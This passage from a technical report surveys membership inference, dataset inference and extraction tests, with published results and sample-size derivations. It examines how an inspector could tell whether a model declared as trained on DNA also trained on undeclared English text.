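| Weights (millions) | Training texts (millions) | AUC |
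|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 7 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 15.1 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 24.4 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 30.2 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 50.9 | 0.553 |

LiRA beats chance only modestly on language models trained in the ordinary way. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 would catch about 6 in 100 members at a false positive rate of 1%.

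The AUC does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues are not sure why it dips at 489 million weights, but suggest that small differences between training runs may be partly responsible. The pattern was much clearer when they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts. The test then identified more of the larger models' training texts at every false positive rate they examined. This suggests that model size matters mainly in relation to the amount of training data.

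An inspector is unlikely to train 128 reference models. With four, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.594 on the 140-million-weight model, while another method, RMIA, reached 0.643. With 64, LiRA did better than RMIA, reaching 0.678 compared with 0.658. RMIA would therefore be the better choice for an inspector who can retrain the declared model only a few times. For the hypothetical DNA model, four retrainings on 16 H100 chips would take about five weeks.

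#### Repeated texts

Single-text tests worked much better when the model had trained on the same texts more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights for one pass over a full dataset, and the test had an AUC of 0.620. When they instead used two passes over half of the data, which takes the same amount of compute, the AUC was 0.744. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over its 7 million texts to 0.797 after ten.

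The strongest results came from a smaller dataset. When a model of the same 140-million-weight design was trained on about 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. If a model is trained on a small collection many times, the test can identify almost exactly which texts were in it.

The gains in AUC, however, exaggerate the benefit to an inspector. In the two-pass experiment with the 44-million-weight model, the second pass did not significantly improve the true positive rate at low false positive rates. At the lowest of these rates, the test did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first. Most of the improvement came at false positive rates so high that an inspector would accuse honest developers too often.

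The training recipe also affects a test's power. The 0.573 after one pass and the 0.678 in the table both come from 140-million-weight models trained once on about 7 million texts. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. An inspector therefore can't take a test's power from a published experiment, even one that matches her case in model size and amount of data. She would have to measure it on models she trains herself with the declared recipe and some known English text.

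#### How far to trust one verdict

An AUC averages over many texts, so it doesn't show how unreliable the individual verdicts are. To examine this, Hayes and colleagues used 128 models, each trained on a different random half of a pool of almost 17 million texts. They treated each model in turn as the suspect and used the others as references. For each text, they took the roughly 64 models that had trained on it and expressed LiRA's verdict as the probability that the model had trained on the text, with 50% meaning no evidence either way.

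The average probability for these true members was 54.3%. For a typical text, its standard deviation across models was about 14 percentage points. The same article could therefore look like a member in one model and a non-member in another, although both had trained on it. Many correct verdicts were statistically no different from coin flips. A researcher with 64 suspect models can average out this variation, but an inspector has only the one model the developer gave her. In a related experiment, 16 suspect models of the same design had similar AUCs, yet the test failed badly on one of them at low false positive rates.

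Long texts and texts with unusual words tended to be easier to detect. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect than texts from the beginning, which Hayes and colleagues describe as more likely to be "forgotten". This difference appeared within a single training run on uniform web text. If a developer trained on web pages first and then on hundreds of billions of letters of DNA, the pages could become much harder to detect than the early texts in this run, but these experiments do not measure how much harder.

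The highest scores were not conclusive either. Hayes and colleagues found that of the 1,000 texts LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million weights, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the whole pool were members, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If an inspector initially believed that 1% of her candidate articles were members, the same evidence would raise her probability for a top-ranked article to about 2.4%.

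The researchers then tested whether the model would reproduce any of the 713 true members by giving it the first 50 tokens of each text and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the text that was easiest to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the continuation. Membership inference can therefore detect traces of training that are far too weak for extraction, and failing to extract a text is poor evidence that the developer did not use it.

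### Matched members and non-members

The models in the LiRA experiments had at most a billion weights and trained on only one kind of text. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Tao Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and a wider range of data, using OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion weights whose developers published all the training data. (A different Shi introduced Min-K%.) From that data they built sets of members and non-members for nine sources, including web pages, code, academic papers and mathematics problems.

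They took four steps to make the two groups alike:

1. They collected candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, either from files that had been held out or from material that the OLMo developers had left unused.
2. Where the developers had kept only texts above a quality cutoff, they took non-members from just below the cutoff and members from just above it.
3. They discarded every candidate in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences appeared in the training data.
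4. They searched for a set of members that matched the remaining non-members in length and word frequencies, and in dates where these were available.

As a check, they trained a blind word-counting classifier on each source. Its AUC was always within 0.02 of 0.5, so word counts alone could no longer separate the training texts from the others.

Shi and colleagues then ran 18 membership tests. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best average AUC, at 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, plain loss 0.65, and the more elaborate Min-K%++ 0.56. The average over the 15 tests that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the one with 13 billion weights, and then only to 0.61 for the largest.

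The other three tests learn from texts that the tester already knows were or were not in the training data. The best of these also reached an AUC of 0.68 when it was trained and tested on the same source. When Shi and colleagues trained it on the other eight sources, its AUC fell to 0.61. An inspector's classifier would have to carry over from DNA to English, a much bigger change than the one between those sources.

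#### Web text and code

The overall figure of 0.68 conceals large differences between kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC over 16 of the tests, and over the eight that worked best overall:

| Kind of text | 16 tests | Best eight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Python code | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Java code | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Academic papers | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 0.60 | 0.61 |
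| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The AUC is about 0.6 for web pages and code, the material that an inspector would most expect to find. The difference between the two is too small to interpret. The web set has about 150 members and 150 non-members, which gives its AUC a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the Java set is much smaller. The advantage that Duan and colleagues found for GitHub code mostly disappears here.

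The exception is mathematics written specially for training or testing models. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and on the largest OLMo 2 model the zlib ratio identified its members almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Mathematics from ordinary web pages and forums was no easier to detect than other text. Shi and colleagues concluded that repetition could not explain the GSM8K result, since the web pages in their sample had about nine copies each in the training data and were still hard to detect. But their count may understate how often the mathematics problems appeared in training. OLMo 2 trained on GSM8K in the middle of its training and again at the end, the second time with worked examples before each problem, and a count of exact copies could miss such reuse.

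GSM8K could be a useful probe for an inspector. A developer who secretly wanted a general model would have some reason to train on it. It is also officially split into training and test problems, so the test problems can serve as similar non-members, provided the developer did not train on them too. But a low AUC would only suggest that the model had not trained on GSM8K, and a developer can easily leave out a few thousand school problems.

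The results were similar on other models. On OLMo 3, the five best tests detected GSM8K members with AUCs of 0.95 or more. On three models from outside the OLMo family, the AUCs for web pages and web mathematics were between 0.51 and 0.64.

These figures may still be a little too high. The third step above removes non-members that share many phrases with the training data, as did the filter that raised Duan and colleagues' AUCs so much. The blind check does not rule out this inflation, because a word-counting classifier can't detect differences in longer phrases. Matching word frequencies probably reduces the effect, but nobody has measured how much remains.

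#### When the match is removed

To find out how much the matching mattered, Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones for seven of the nine sources, keeping the same non-members. One test's AUC changed by 0.42, and the AUC of every test they compared changed significantly on at least three sources.

On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. An inspector who compares badly matched texts could therefore miss text the model was trained on, or wrongly flag text it wasn't trained on. She can't correct for the mismatch by subtracting a standard amount, because the error depends on the test and the kind of text.

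One test, ReCaLL, worked backwards on matched data. It puts a known non-member in front of the text and measures how much this changes the model's predictions, on the assumption that the change is larger for members. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, so it ranked non-members above members nine times out of ten. The rigid format of the problems apparently turned the added text into a helpful example. An inspector who had tried ReCaLL only on ordinary prose would have had no warning of this.

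### Do newer scores change the picture?

The 18 tests in OLMo-Detect do not include Ke and colleagues' free-energy score, which corrects each token's surprise for the model's uncertainty at that point. The most similar test included is Min-K%++, which makes a similar correction and did much worse than plain Min-K%. Shi and colleagues suspect that such corrections remove part of the membership signal along with the noise. The free-energy score may avoid this problem because it lets the tester choose the strength of the correction. Showing that it does would require running it on matched sets, because a good result on a benchmark that splits texts by date would not be enough. Kwak and Kim's Gap-K% would also need to be run on matched sets.

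The sequence-aware version of LiRA from Rossi and colleagues is a stronger candidate for exceeding these results. Hayes and colleagues describe their AUCs as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. But their LiRA uses only each text's average loss, so a test that uses each token's loss separately could in principle exceed an AUC of 0.7 on the same models. Such a test also suits controlled experiments, because a researcher can assign texts to models at random, as Hayes and colleagues did. It still needs reference models, and it cannot detect a text that left no trace in the model.

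### Fine-tuned models

Membership inference has a much better record on fine-tuned models. Duan and colleagues point out that many earlier successes involved more than ten passes over the training data, either in fine-tuning or in training masked models. Fine-tuning also usually comes last and uses a small dataset, so the model has little time to forget the texts. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, repeated passes, late exposure and small datasets all made membership easier to detect.

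Tests can fail to detect text even when a model was fine-tuned on it. OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned it twice on a set of roughly 900,000 instructions and answers. OLMo-Detect includes two parts of this set, on which the best eight tests had average AUCs of 0.59 and 0.62. For a later stage, which trained the models to prefer some answers to others, the AUC was 0.50. LiRA, by contrast, reached 0.864 after two training passes over 524,000 web pages. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since none in OLMo-Detect trains its own reference models, unlike LiRA. The OLMo models had also learned English from an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, so they may have needed to learn less from each new example.

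### Which case a narrow model resembles

Developers of narrow models may train on their declared data, such as DNA, many times because the supply is limited. That would make the DNA easy to test for membership, but the inspector already has it. Her test depends on how often the model was trained on the undeclared text. Developers have little reason to repeat ordinary web text, because it is plentiful. They are more likely to train for several epochs on a small collection of instructions or textbooks.

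The hypothetical DNA model has 7 billion weights, and one per cent of its training data is undeclared English. That is 3 billion characters, or roughly 750 million tokens at about four characters per token, the equivalent of nearly 2 million web pages of the average length in C4. Hayes and colleagues varied the amount of training data for a 140-million-weight model that saw each text once. The highest AUC was 0.753, for about a million texts, and it was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. The DNA model would have seen a similar amount of English and is fifty times larger, and its size alone should make its training texts easier to detect. But it would also have trained on 297 billion letters of DNA, and none of these experiments mixed two such different kinds of data.

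If the developer spread the English evenly through training and used each page once, the single-pass experiments are the closest match, with AUCs between about 0.55 and 0.75. If the English came first, the AUC would probably be lower. If the developer went over a small collection five or ten times near the end of training, the AUC could be above 0.9, provided that the inspector has the right texts and the resources for reference models.

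## Dataset inference: pooling weak signals over a collection

An AUC of 0.55 or 0.6 is nearly useless for deciding whether a developer used one particular article. But if the inspector suspects a whole collection, such as every article in an encyclopedia, she can score thousands of its texts. If the developer used the collection, the scores will tend slightly towards membership, and averaging thousands of them may make that tendency detectable. Dataset inference relies on this average. It began in 2021 as a test for classifiers, which tend to place training examples further from the boundary between categories than fresh examples. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

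### How the test works

The tester needs two sets of texts. The *suspect set* comes from the collection that the developer may have used. The held-out set comes from the same source, but the developer cannot have used it. Maini and colleagues give the example of a writer who suspects that a company trained on her published book and who still has unpublished drafts of its chapters. The drafts can serve as the held-out set. The test then has five steps:

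1. The tester divides each set at random into a part A and a part B.
2. She runs the texts in both A parts through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text. They include plain loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with copies of the text that contain typos or synonyms.
3. She fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the 52 scores. The fitting program chooses the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts.
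4. She computes the same weighted sum for the B parts, using up to 1,000 texts from each.
5. She compares the two averages with a one-sided t-test. The resulting p-value is the chance that the suspect average would fall at least this far below the held-out average if there were no real difference between the sets.

Maini and colleagues conclude that the developer used the suspect set if the p-value is below 0.1.

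The method weights several scores because no single score works on every kind of text. Swapping in synonyms separated members from non-members fairly well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on biomedical abstracts. The B parts contain fresh texts because fitting 52 weights can produce some difference between any two samples, even two from the same pile. A difference that exists only by chance in the A parts should disappear in the B parts.

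To depend less on one lucky division, Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the p-values:

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i).$$

If each of the ten values is 0.01, the combined value is 0.096. A cutoff of 0.1 on the combined value is therefore about as strict as a cutoff of 0.01 on a single division.

The experiments used Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile, with 1,000 texts per set. On the model with 12 billion weights, the test flagged the training texts of all 20 subsets, often with p-values around 10^-30 or lower. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. The test did better on larger models and on models whose training data still contained duplicates.

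The check for false alarms compared two groups of 500 held-out texts from each subset of the Pile, and the test flagged none of the 20 pairs. No false alarms in 20 trials is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 14%. Both groups also came from the held-out portion, so this check could not reveal a difference between the held-out and training portions. There may well be a small one, because the held-out portion excludes texts that duplicate training texts.

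A later comparison found weaker results for small models. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, ran the test on 22 Pile subsets as a baseline for their own method. On Pythia with 410 million weights, it detected 59% of the training sets at a false positive rate of 5%. On a different model with 20 billion weights, it detected 77%.

### How many texts the test needs

The gain from pooling is easy to calculate under two assumptions: the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and the texts are independent of each other. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

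$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of about 0.18, which means that the two curves almost coincide.

An average over n texts varies less than a single score. Its standard deviation is 1/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). For a false positive rate of 1%, the tester must set her cutoff 2.33 of these standard deviations above zero. For 90% power, the true difference d must lie another 1.28 above the cutoff. This gives

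$$d = (2.33 + 1.28)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{26}{d^2}.$$

| AUC on single texts | d | Texts needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 20,700 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 820 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 200 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 47 |

These counts cover only the B parts, and the tester needs more texts to fit the weights, but they are still modest. For general web pages and the largest Pythia model, the AUC of 0.516 that Duan and colleagues found for plain loss would require about 8,100 pages per side. The AUC of 0.582 for the reference comparison would require about 300 per side.

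The tester needs many more texts if the developer used only part of the suspect set. If he used a tenth of it, the average shift is a tenth as large, and she needs a hundred times as many texts, or 82,000 instead of 820. In general, if he used a fraction f, she needs 1/f² times as many. The shift also shrinks if he used some of the held-out texts. If he used the whole suspect set and half of the held-out set, the shift is halved and she needs four times as many texts.

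This dilution matters a great deal for ordinary web text. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical DNA model picked its nearly 2 million undeclared web pages at random from an archive of 2 billion, and the inspector tests a random sample from that archive against held-out pages. Only about one suspect page in a thousand would be a member. At an AUC of 0.55 for single pages, she would need about 820 million pages in each set. Learning English from the 2 million pages would also lower the model's loss on all the other pages, but equally in both sets, so the test would not detect it. Dataset inference works best on collections that a developer would take whole, such as an encyclopedia or a set of instructions and answers.

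#### From sentences to collections

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how success grows with the amount of text. They adapted the test so that it gives a score to a unit of any size, and applied it to Pythia with 6.9 billion weights. A "paragraph" in their experiments is a passage that fits into the model's input, which for Pythia means at most 2,048 tokens. The AUCs were:

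| Unit | arXiv papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paragraph | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Document | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

AUC rises with collection size, as the derivation predicts, but more slowly. If arXiv papers gave independent scores and a single paper had an AUC of 0.70, averaging over 20 papers should give an AUC of 0.99, but collections of a few dozen papers did barely better than chance. This comparison is rough because Puerto and colleagues combined scores differently for documents and for collections. Still, an inspector shouldn't rely on the formula alone when planning a test.

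The figures for 500 documents are also less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, so Puerto and colleagues built 1,000 collections that overlap heavily. A chance difference between the papers used in training and the held-out papers would recur in most of these collections, so they don't count as 1,000 separate trials. For Hacker News, Puerto and colleagues report an AUC of 0.71 ± 0.34, a range that includes results worse than guessing.

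### Pooling magnifies every difference

The derivation does not assume that the shift d comes from training. If the suspect texts are slightly easier to predict than the held-out texts for some other reason, averaging reveals that difference equally well. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of 0.514, which is far too small to notice in single texts. With about 10,400 texts per side, a test at a nominal false positive rate of 1% will detect this shift 90% of the time, even if the developer never used either set.

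Adding more texts makes this error more likely. An inspector who thinks the developer used only a tenth of the collection might collect 82,000 texts per side to detect a shift of 0.018 standard deviations. Her test would detect a difference of that size just as reliably if it had nothing to do with training.

A difference between the sets in either direction can cause a false alarm, even though the t-test is one-sided, because the weights in step 3 can be negative. If the suspect texts are harder for the model, the fitting program gives the loss a negative weight, and the suspect texts still end up with the lower sums.

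A held-out set therefore has to match the suspect set almost exactly. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried this in what should have been an easy case. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them for one epoch. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts, which the model had not trained on and which differed only by chance. The test wrongly flagged the suspect group in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. In one version, a small neural network that read only the texts could barely tell the groups apart (AUC 0.52), so a near-chance score from a blind classifier doesn't guarantee that the match is good enough.

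Zhao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to differences in topic between posts. Dependence between passages from the same post probably contributes too. The five versions took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and a t-test over passages treats each one as independent evidence. If there are 25 passages per post and the scores of two passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the t-test assumes, and a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes about 10%. If passages from one post end up in both part A and part B, the weights can also fit quirks of particular posts that reappear in the final test. An inspector can avoid both errors by assigning whole documents to A or B and averaging the scores within each document before the t-test, but a shift in topic or style between the sets would remain.

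#### Where an inspector could find held-out texts

Only a few cooperating authors supply unpublished drafts, and drafts differ from finished chapters in obvious ways. Articles written after the model was finished are plentiful, but they are newer than the text being tested. Maini and colleagues replaced the older pages in the WikiMIA benchmark with Wikipedia pages from the Pile's held-out portion, so Pythia had trained on neither the replacements nor the newer pages. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

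The best source would be a publisher who picked articles at random before publication and kept them private, but few have had a reason to do so. The official test portions of benchmarks such as GSM8K look like a convenient substitute.

The inspector can run the same test on a control model that trained on neither set. A published general model will do if it predates every text in both sets. If the test also flags the suspect set on the control model, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to the developer's training. A negative result on the control model is weaker evidence that the sets are comparable, because the same difference in style can affect two models differently.

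### The 2026 retest

Most of the results so far come from Pythia and the Pile, where a random held-out portion exists. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert reported how well dataset inference works elsewhere. They tried to determine whether models had trained on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions for comparing models. They ran three methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights: dataset inference, a variant with a synthetic held-out set, and CoDeC, a contamination score for kinds of text. Of the 335 verdicts they could check against known training data, 201 (60%) were correct.

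The 335 verdicts involve a few datasets and families of related models, so an inspector could not expect the same 60% accuracy in a new case. Dataset inference did best, with 105 correct verdicts out of 144. Separating the sets that a model trained on from those it did not makes the method's errors easier to see. For the Polish models, the second and third columns follow from the study's counts of correct verdicts.

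| Models | Training sets flagged | Other sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Pythia models | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 OLMo 2 models | 3 of 3 | 6 of 15 |
| 7 medical models | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 11 Polish models | 4 of 15 | 8 of 51 |
| Total | 23 of 48 | 14 of 96 |

So the test missed more than half of the training sets. The overall false positive rate of 15% also understates the risk to an honest developer accused of using a well-known dataset. In 72 of the 96 cases in the last column, the suspect texts came from a held-out, validation or test portion, and the test raised no false alarms. In the other 24, the suspect texts were a published training portion that the model had not trained on, which is the situation such a developer would be in. The test raised a false alarm in 14 of these 24 cases.

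#### Common Crawl

The Pythia part of the study repeats the original experiment with 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets. At all four model sizes, the test detected the training texts from Hacker News, Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) and Europarl (European Parliament proceedings). It missed the web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, at every size, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. According to the study's summary, the test separates training from held-out texts at all sizes, but the study's tables show these four misses.

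Common Crawl is the worst subset for an inspector to miss, because it is the most obvious source for a developer who wants undeclared text. However, the retest used a reduced version of the method. Its configuration lists only a few scores, based on the loss, the zlib ratio and the most extreme token probabilities, and it fits the weights on 250 texts per side instead of 1,000. Maini and colleagues, who did detect Common Crawl, found they needed the scores based on altered copies of a text for this subset. An inspector should use the full set of scores, although nobody has shown that it would have let the retest detect Common Crawl.

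#### False alarms on MMLU and DROP

The retest of OLMo 2 covered three benchmarks. The developers had used the training portion of GSM8K, but they had not used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, or DROP, which asks for calculations based on a paragraph of text. Zarzecki and colleagues used the official test portion of each benchmark as the held-out set. Dataset inference flagged all three training portions on all three OLMo 2 models.

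The test correctly flagged GSM8K, but since it also flags MMLU and DROP, it would probably have flagged GSM8K even on a model that wasn't trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the official portions differ in difficulty, style or construction. For example, a benchmark's creators may check the test questions more carefully than the training questions. Running the test on a control model would have revealed the difference.

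#### Medical and Polish models

The medical models are closest to the inspector's case because their developers specialised them for one domain. But the developers started from general language models, which had already learned English well before training on any medical question. Each English text might affect a model trained mostly on DNA more strongly, or the model might forget more of the text by the end of training, and the retest can't show which.

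Dataset inference detected one set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA, in four of the seven models. It missed the other, MedQA-USMLE, in all seven. The lowest p-value for MedQA-USMLE was 0.17, and four were above 0.6.

The eleven Polish models belong to a family called PLLuM. Some are base models, and others were further trained on instructions. A few also went through a final stage called alignment, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Six of the models were trained on two sets of instructions, and the test detected only one of these twelve uses. It had over 1,000 examples per set. By the formula above, that should be roughly enough to detect training when single examples give an AUC of 0.55, so the signal in single examples was probably weaker than that.

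On the alignment data, by contrast, the test flagged the training portion in all eleven models, although only three had trained on it. The three correct results are therefore no evidence that the test can tell which models trained on the data.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not public. The test flagged GSM8K in every model family except Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on it. This inference is weak because the test missed 25 of 48 known training sets.

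### Generating the held-out set

If no natural held-out set matches the suspect set, Zhao and colleagues propose having a language model write one. Simply asking a chatbot to paraphrase the suspect texts doesn't work. When they tried this with GPT-4, a small neural network could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because the paraphrases used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often.

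Zhao and colleagues solve this by training a generator on the suspect collection. The tester cuts the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a general language model on most of them. She then gives the generator the first part of each remaining passage and has it write a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set. Both kinds of ending continue the same openings, so they match in topic and position. In their experiments, the AUC of the small network fell to 0.52.

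As the blogger's posts showed, even that is not close enough, so the method adds a correction. The tester trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, one using only the text and the other using both the text and membership scores from the model under test. If the developer never used the collection, the scores should add little information beyond the text. If the developer did use it, the real endings should get unusually high membership scores, and the second classifier should do better. A t-test then checks whether the second classifier's advantage is larger than chance would explain. Zhao and colleagues also force the weights of the membership scores to be positive, which prevents false alarms caused by negative weights.

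The correction depends on the text-only classifier detecting nearly everything that distinguishes the generated endings. In these experiments that classifier is a tiny two-layer network, while the model under test may have billions of weights. The large model's loss could reflect clumsy or overly simple phrasing that the tiny network misses, which would give the second classifier an advantage even if the developer had not trained on the text.

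On the blogger's posts, the method got both cases right. For posts the model had trained on, the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556, with a p-value of 0.01. For posts it had not trained on, the AUC went from 0.538 to 0.539, with a p-value of 0.13. On 16 Pile subsets and a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the method was correct in all 32 tests at a cutoff of 0.05. But four of the sets the model had not trained on, including GitHub code and Stack Exchange, had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false alarms at the cutoff of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

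Zarzecki and colleagues also retested this method, at a cutoff of 0.1. When the generator had only about 2,000 texts per subset to learn from, its endings were easy to recognise, and the text-only classifier had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct, whereas always answering "not used" would have got 16 right. The method detected none of the 16 training sets and wrongly flagged the held-out texts from Hacker News at all four model sizes.

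They then repeated the test with the generated texts that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset. This time 23 of 32 verdicts were correct, with no false alarms. The method detected Hacker News at all four sizes and Europarl at the three larger ones. It still missed Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every size, though Zhao and colleagues had detected both with p-values of 0.002 or less. The two teams used different versions of Pythia, but it isn't clear whether that explains the difference.

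An inspector would usually be in the second situation, since she can feed the generator as much of Wikipedia or Common Crawl as she likes. On this evidence, a synthetic held-out set gives her some protection against accusing an honest developer but much less assurance of catching a dishonest one, since the method detected 7 of 16 training sets and no web pages.

### Working from the model's answers alone

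All the tests above need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. Two methods from 2025 work without them. These methods are more useful to outsiders, and to inspectors whose agreement grants less access than the 2025 draft does, than to an inspector who holds the weights.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the suspect model's answers with those of reference models. The tester takes five published models that did not train on the suspect dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. She then selects the questions on which fine-tuning moved the answers of all five clearly towards the dataset's own answers. On these questions, she checks whether the suspect model answers more like the fine-tuned copies or the originals. If it answers more like the fine-tuned copies on most of them, she concludes that the developer used the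 dataset.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on four public sets of instructions and answers. For each set, they used 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that had not, and the method classified every model correctly. It began to fail when a model had not trained on the suspect set but had trained on very similar data. To test this, they split each dataset in half, fine-tuned 20 models on one half, and used the other half as the suspect set. The method wrongly flagged two of the 20 models on one dataset and three on another. Adding more reference models corrected some of these errors but left fewer usable questions, often under 50, so a few chance changes could reverse a result.

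This method can also miss models trained on only part of a dataset. When the developer trained on a random half, it missed three of ten models on two of the datasets. It also needs question-and-answer data, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, not on the web pages or books in a model's initial training.

Xiong and colleagues' method, *CatShift*, can handle ordinary text, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the suspect model, as some commercial services allow. She fine-tunes it on several hundred texts from the suspect set and measures how much this changes its completions of other texts from that set. She then repeats the procedure with texts known not to be in the training data. The premise is that fine-tuning on text the model has seen before restores what it had partly forgotten, so its completions change more than they do after fine-tuning on unfamiliar text.

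On Pythia with 410 million weights, CatShift detected the training texts of 15 of 22 Pile subsets and raised no false alarms. It did worst on arXiv, perhaps because scientific papers are too varied to leave a common trace. Xiong and colleagues also tested three other models, and CatShift raised one false alarm on each of two of them. They expect CatShift to fail if the model retained little of the collection, if the collection overlaps heavily with other training data, or if the service permits only slight fine-tuning.

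CatShift still needs a held-out set that matches the suspect set. Fine-tuning on legal documents would presumably change a model's completions of legal documents more than its completions of recipes, whatever the model had trained on before. The premise is also doubtful for a model that has learned only DNA. All English is unfamiliar to such a model, and fine-tuning on a few hundred English texts might change its completions drastically. Nobody has tried CatShift on such a model.

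The other black-box method has a more basic problem, because it requires the suspect model to answer questions in English, which a model trained only on DNA could not do. If the inspector can get sensible answers at all, they are stronger evidence against the declaration than a comparison with reference models would be.

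## Extraction: recovering the text itself

Membership scores measure how well a model predicts a text, while extraction tests check whether the model can reproduce it. If a model supposedly trained only on DNA continues the opening of a novel word for word, most people will find that more convincing than a p-value.

### The standard measurement

The tester splits a suspect text into a *prefix* and a *suffix*, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Each part is often 50 tokens long, a little under 40 English words. Most researchers use greedy decoding, where the model picks its most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always gives the same output.

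Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model has memorised almost perfectly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia with 12 billion weights. After a 50-token prefix, the next 36 tokens of the training text were all the model's first choices. The 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different token and diverged from the original. Had it chosen the correct token, every later one would have been a first choice again. When the model instead sampled each token from its 40 most probable ones, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

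Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts a tester needs. They call a text *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n independent attempts produce the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. Let q be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens:

$$q = \prod_{i=a+1}^{a+k} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

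One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The tester wants at least one success with probability p, so she needs 1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or (1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − p. She then takes logarithms and divides by log(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

In the Pythia example, q is 0.162. For a 90% chance of success, n must be at least log(0.1)/log(0.838), or about 13.03, so the tester needs 14 attempts.

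An inspector with the token probabilities does not have to make any attempts. She runs the text through the model once, multiplies the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, and calculates n. This table does so for a 50-token suffix in which every token has the same probability:

| Probability of each token | Chance of the whole suffix (q) | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 3 |
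| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10^-16 | about 2.6 × 10^15 |

If L is the average loss on the suffix in bits per token, q equals 2^(−kL). A text is easy to extract only if L is close to zero. Training on a text once may lower its loss from 3.0 to 2.9, which LiRA can sometimes detect, but the text remains impossible to extract.

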